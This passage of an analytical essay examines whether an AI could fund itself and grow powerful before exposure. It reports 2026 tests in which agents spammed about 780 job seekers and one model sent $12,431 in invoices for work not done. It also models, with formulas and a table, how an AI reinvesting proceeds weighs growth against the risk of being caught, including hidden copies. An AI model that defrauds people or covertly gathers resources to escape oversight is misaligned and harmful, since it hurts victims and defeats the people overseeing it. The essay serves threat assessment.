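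Spending the money would also attract attention. Radcliffe reports that within days of the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and urged exchanges, tracing companies and others to block transactions with them. Few suppliers could rent anyone 194,000 chips, so investigators would know where to look. Smaller orders through many front companies would be harder to spot, but someone would have to sign for each one.

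### Agents that try to pay their own way

An AI might avoid theft altogether if it could earn its running costs honestly. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue, *E*[*R*], at least covers its operating costs:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model use) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transaction fees) + *C*(failed attempts)

According to the paper, as long as such an agent depends on one host, whoever controls that host can shut it down, however much money the agent has.

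In several real-world tests in 2026, AI agents failed to break even. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over an iPhone app with 61 users and had 24 hours to grow the business. It gained five users, brought in no revenue, and lost $447. It improved the code but spent much of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

The same company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on other things. Nearly all of them paused their own work for most of the time. One collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent so much spam that a recipient complained publicly.

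Another model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers immediately voided the invoices, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. About a quarter of the total would have covered the costs of all seven models. If the models had equal costs, less than 4 percent would have been enough to cover Qwen's. Fraud may therefore be an easier way for an agent to break even than honest work, at least until people complain.

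Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes a later test whose rules prohibited that kind of behaviour. They banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money, according to the organizers' results page, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The businesses made 12 sales in total and lost an average of $183 each. GPT-6.2 Astra, which made no sales, lost the least.

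Few human businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours, so this doesn't show that the models couldn't earn a living over a year. They do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running vending machines with an average of about $15,500. But the real tests also required the models to get strangers to notice a new business and trust it with their money, which may be hard to simulate.

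### Growth against exposure

Suppose an AI does find a way to make money, honest or not, and puts all of it into the next operation. Whether it can grow powerful before someone stops it depends on two rates. Let *g* be the share by which each operation increases its money, and *h* the chance that an operation exposes it. If it starts with *M* and exposure ends everything, then after *n* operations

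money if still unexposed = *M*(1 + *g*)ⁿ

chance of being unexposed = (1 − *h*)ⁿ

The table shows two invented cases in which the AI wants to turn $1 million into $1 billion.

| | Growth wins | Exposure wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from each operation (*g*) | 100% | 10% |
| Risk in each operation (*h*) | 5% | 5% |
| Operations needed | 10 | 73 |
| Chance of reaching $1 billion | 60% | 2.4% |

The risk in each operation is the same, but an AI that grows slowly has to take it 73 times. In general, the chance of multiplying the money *R* times is about

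*R*^(−*k*), where *k* = −ln(1 − *h*)/ln(1 + *g*)

When both rates are small, *k* is close to *h*/*g*. Being more cautious therefore helps an AI little if it halves both the risk and the profit of each operation, because the AI then needs twice as many operations.

The average can be misleading in the second case. After 73 operations it is about $25 million, or 25 times the starting sum, but 98 percent of attempts end with nothing. An AI with hundreds of copies might still accept those odds, since about one copy in 42 would reach $1 billion if catching one didn't help investigators find the others.

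Assuming a constant 5 percent risk probably overstates the AI's chances, because larger operations attract more attention. If the risk began at 1 percent and doubled each time the money did, the AI would have only an 18 percent chance of completing seven operations. If it succeeded, it would have $128 million, but the next operation would certainly expose it. Doubling the money also becomes harder as the sums grow, because few targets hold billions of dollars.

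The consequences of exposure matter even more. If each exposure in the slow case cost the AI half its money instead of ending the campaign, the AI would almost certainly reach $1 billion eventually, after about 125 operations on average. This scenario is closer to the situation of North Korea's hackers, or of an AI with copies that investigators couldn't reach.

### What the cases say about the two rates

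The real cases show little sign of fast growth through reinvestment. Excluding each year's largest theft, the amount North Korea stole barely grew from 2024 to 2026, and the criminals behind the Coinbase theft only partly succeeded in building on it. For AI agents that follow the law, *g* has so far been negative. Andon Labs' 15 businesses lost about 18 percent of their starting money in just over three days.

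The exposure rate is even harder to estimate. If we treat the arrests that damaged Scattered Spider as a single exposure after 120 alleged intrusions, *h* was below 1 percent per intrusion. But police arrested the leader of the Twitter hackers 16 days after his most famous attack. Groups that last for 120 intrusions are also unusually lucky or skilled, and groups that police caught after their first attempt are not well known.

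*h* would also rise with the number of people who might talk, and fall if the AI could do their jobs itself. We can't tell from criminals' arrest records how quickly a hosting company would notice that a customer was secretly an AI, or whether shutting down one copy would stop the others. The business tests don't help either, because the agents in them weren't hiding from anyone.
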